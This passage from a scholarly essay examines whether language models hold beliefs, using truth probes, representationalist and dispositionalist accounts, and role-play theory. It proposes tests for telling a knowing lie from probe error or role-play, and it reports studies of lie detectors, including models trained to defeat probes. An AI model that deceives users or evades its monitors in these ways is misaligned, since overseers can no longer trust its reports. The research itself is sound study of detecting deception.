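Haller and colleagues found that better training data largely fixes this failure, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on negation. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with certainty, so they use settled facts. On settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe that detects one of these properties will get the same labels right. Truth and popularity might differ on the capital of Australia, because many people think it is Sydney. A probe that had learned to detect popular claims could give "Sydney" a high score whatever the model represented as true.

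Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search. Their probes nearly met its condition that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, but were only 50% to 57% accurate, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Some had simply learned which sentences contained a negation. The condition is easy to meet because, for any claim x and any property P,

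Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

If the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed is 0.6, the probability that it is false or not widely believed is 0.4. This example slightly overstates the problem, because a probe has to apply the same rule to a sentence and its negation, and people may have no opinion on either. For well-known facts, though, a rule such as "most people believe this" gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that sum to nearly 1.

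They also warn against treating a probe's score as the model's degree of confidence. Training adjusts the probe to reduce its errors but doesn't change the model. A score of 0.1 for "Sydney" therefore needn't mean that the model gives Sydney a 10% chance of being the capital.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a language model can't track the truth because it only predicts the next token. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text. But models may predict text well enough without doing so, so Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

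### Tests for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Score settled facts that the probe has never seen |
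| Coherence | The scores respect logic and don't depend on wording | Compare "The cup is to the right of the dog" with "The dog is to the left of the cup", and each with its negation |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the hidden states works across subjects | Train the probe on cities and test it on plants |
| Use | The model draws on the representation to produce its output | Push the state for a fact towards "false" and see whether advice that depends on the fact gets worse |

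For the last test, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests it was using the representation. Steering experiments such as Yang and Jia's provide partial evidence of this kind.

The use standard is hard to apply to dishonest replies. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would say different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can predict how changing its beliefs would affect its replies.

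Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model could track the truth differently for different subjects, and then no single probe would read all its beliefs. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found during conversations are failures of uniformity across contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation, so their standards don't limit how much a probe's score may change after a challenge.

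Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks the more general question of when a hidden state represents a property at all. Her three conditions each come with a test:

- *Information*: The hidden states carry information about the property. Researchers can test this by training a probe and checking that it works on new inputs.
- *Use*: The model uses that information for its task. Researchers change the hidden state so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties barely change, then check whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
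- *Misrepresentation*: The state can be wrong about the property. Researchers take an input the model handles badly, move the state towards the correct value, and check whether the output improves.

Removing information from a model suggests that the model was using it only if the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the removal has disturbed something else.

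Harding illustrates the third test with a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing that representation to a noun should make it accept the sentence. The same test could identify an honest mistake by a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital. If that answer has a high truth score and lowering the score makes the model answer "Canberra", the false representation was probably causing the error. If the score is already low, the error must have another cause.

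Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since any representation of truth could assign a claim the wrong value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it from its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure.

A state could meet Harding's conditions and still not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining also represents the world, but an imagined scene, unlike a belief, isn't defective for being false. Likewise, the internal signal for what Darwin would have endorsed could help a model speak as Darwin without being a belief.

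### Inner states, dispositions and roles

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted theory of belief. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that represents the world and guides behaviour. On this view, a probe that met the standards above would provide fairly direct evidence of what a model believes, and the model's reply would be only one effect of that belief. This makes lying easy to describe, because a model can say something other than what its inner state represents.

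Dispositionalists identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, sometimes including thoughts and feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version in relation to AI agents. On this version, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever the brain mechanism behind it. In his view, we care about people's beliefs because we care about what they would do, feel and infer, so an account of belief should focus on these. Because he thinks full belief also involves conscious experience, he proposes "belief*" for AI systems, which requires only the behavioural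 dispositions and any cognitive dispositions that can be defined in terms of them. A language model with a belief* would, among other things, consistently state the claim when asked and often rely on it when answering related questions.

On this account, reaffirming "Sydney" after a challenge is itself evidence that the model believes*, since believing a claim normally involves standing by it. But the reply shows only one disposition in the pattern. If the same model sends a tourist who wants to see Australia's parliament to Canberra, it lacks another. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not. He describes their belief as "in-between", and the same could be true of a model that answered one way and planned another.

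This approach is limited for studying reaffirmation because a pattern of dispositions describes what a model would say without explaining why. Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which seems sensible when either kind of evidence could mislead.

The belief may also belong to a character the model is playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part set by its instructions and the conversation. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the world champions. They would say that the model is playing a helpful, truthful person from the standpoint of 2018, and that this character holds the false belief. In their view there is no authentic voice behind the characters, so a probe could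 not discover what the model "really" thinks.

Their account still distinguishes kinds of false statement by how the model behaves. If the model is making things up, its answers should vary widely when researchers regenerate the reply. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, its answers should stay much the same. A deceptive character might also give stable answers, but would have to adapt them to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

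Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and they say it is unclear how far the account applies after further training. Shanahan (2024) has since clarified, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that he is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not denying on metaphysical grounds that models could have beliefs. He argues that the word fits best where someone can go and look whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say. A chatbot that can only produce text is far from this, but one that can search the web is closer. By this standard, it matters more whether a model gives up "Sydney" after looking up the answer than whether it repeats "Sydney" when a user asks if it is sure.

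It is also unclear which entity would hold the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to an entity tied to a particular conversation thread. If he is right, asking the same model in a new chat tests a different entity. A correct answer there would show that the model can answer correctly, but not that the entity in the first conversation believed the same thing.

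### Five explanations of one reaffirmed error

Suppose an open model names Sydney as Australia's capital and reaffirms it after "Are you sure?", while a frozen probe that did well on unseen questions gives "Sydney" a score of 0.08. At least five explanations fit:

- *Knowing falsehood*: The model represents Canberra as the capital but says "Sydney" because an instruction or incentive favours misleading the user.
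- *Knowledge not brought to bear*: The hidden state contains the information that Sydney is wrong, but the computation that produces the reply doesn't draw on it.
- *Conflicting states*: Some of the model's internal states support Sydney and others support Canberra, and neither group governs its behaviour as a whole.
- *Role-bound assertion*: The model is speaking as a character who thinks the capital is Sydney.
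- *Probe error*: The hidden state doesn't mark Sydney as false, and the low score reflects something else.

Researchers should test for probe error first, because the other four explanations assume that the score reflects something about how the model represents the claim. Besides the controls already described, they could ask "Are you sure?" about true answers. If the score for "Paris is the capital of France" also falls to 0.08, the probe is probably responding to the challenge. They could also reword the claim and train a second probe on different data. If none of these checks explains the low score for "Sydney", probe error becomes less likely, though both probes might still be wrong in the same way.

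Probes need a separate check on replies a model gives in an unusual role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. A probe that only detects an odd character could look accurate until researchers compare true and false replies by that character.

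If the probe's reading holds up, the next step is to remove any instruction, incentive or role that might favour the false answer. A model that then reliably answers "Canberra" was probably either knowingly saying something false or playing a role. If it still answers "Sydney", both explanations become less likely, unless training built in the incentive or the role.

To tell a knowing falsehood from role-play, researchers could put the role or incentive back and ask the model to step out of character. A role-player should then answer "Canberra", while a model with a reason to deceive would still have that reason. They could also vary what the listener knows. If the user already has a map with the capital marked, a deceptive model has little to gain from saying "Sydney", but a model playing a character who sincerely thinks it is Sydney should keep saying so. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition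 of a knowing falsehood wouldn't separate the two cases by itself, because it leaves out motive.

A reminder can show that a model knew a fact but failed to use it. If a model names the wrong capital of Australia, researchers could ask where the country's parliament sits, without naming a city, and then ask for the capital again. If the model answers "Canberra" to both and sticks with it, it probably knew the fact but didn't bring it into its first reply. A lying model would have no new reason to stop. This case differs from most of the errors Yang and Jia studied, which the model's hidden states didn't mark as wrong.

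If the states conflict, the reminder shouldn't settle which one is the model's belief. The model might go back to "Sydney" in a quiz but keep using Canberra when planning a trip, even when no role or incentive explains the difference. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats, so one state may not control every task. The strongest evidence of conflict would come from changing the states separately. If changing one affected only the quiz answers and changing the other affected only the travel plans, there would be no good answer to the question of which state was the model's belief.

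Changing the state that the probe reads would also help test the other explanations. If the model is lying, removing its information about Canberra should change how it lies. For example, it might stop avoiding questions about parliament. If the reply never used the information, removing it should not change the reply. The reply should also stay the same if the probe is wrong, so this test can't replace the earlier checks on the probe.

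The explanations can also overlap. A model trained on conversations where assistants stand by their answers might have learned a role in which it repeats "Sydney" without using its knowledge. That would be both a role-bound assertion and a failure to use knowledge.

### Whether to trust the probe or the reply

The main argument for trusting the probe is that a model's words are unreliable evidence of its beliefs. Economists can pay people to forecast honestly. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who gives an event probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't, so they earn the most on average by stating their real confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. They also give the example of a model that recommends job candidates because of their race while citing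 other reasons. Its explanation can't settle how it made the decision, because the explanation is what we want to check.

The opposing argument is that a probe has no independent access to belief. Researchers trust its scores because they matched human labels on statements with known answers, but those statements may be quite unlike a disputed claim that the model has been challenged on. Researchers can also train a model to defeat the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports one such model and recommends using the internal readout alongside other checks.

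In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still did fairly well (0.82 balanced accuracy), partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues had better results with several models that concealed their goals, so performance may depend on how training instils a belief.

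If we always trust the probe when it disagrees with the model's reply, we can't discover that the probe is bad, because no disagreement can count as evidence against it. Always trusting the reply has the same problem, since no disagreement can then count as evidence of a lie.

The model's other behaviour can help decide between the probe and the reply. Researchers can copy the conversation up to the reaffirmed answer and continue each copy with a different task that depends on Australia's capital, such as addressing a letter to a government department or planning a visit to parliament. Using copies partly addresses the concern that the model's belief might differ in a new chat. If the model relies on Canberra in 18 of 20 such tasks, the probe's low score for "Sydney" fits its behaviour better than the reply does. If it relies on Sydney in 18, the reply fits better, and researchers should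 suspect the probe or conclude that the model doesn't use what the probe detects. An even split would suggest that the model has no single belief about the capital, at least in that conversation.

A representationalist and a dispositionalist could often agree about these results, even though they disagree about what a belief is. A representationalist who accepts the use standard expects a belief to affect behaviour somewhere, and a dispositionalist needs more than one reply to establish a pattern. They would still disagree about a model that represented Canberra as the capital but used this only to keep up the lie, in every task, that the capital is Sydney. The representationalist could say that the model believes the capital is Canberra. A dispositionalist who considered only outward behaviour would first have to find a situation, perhaps one without the incentive to lie, in which the model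 would act on that belief.
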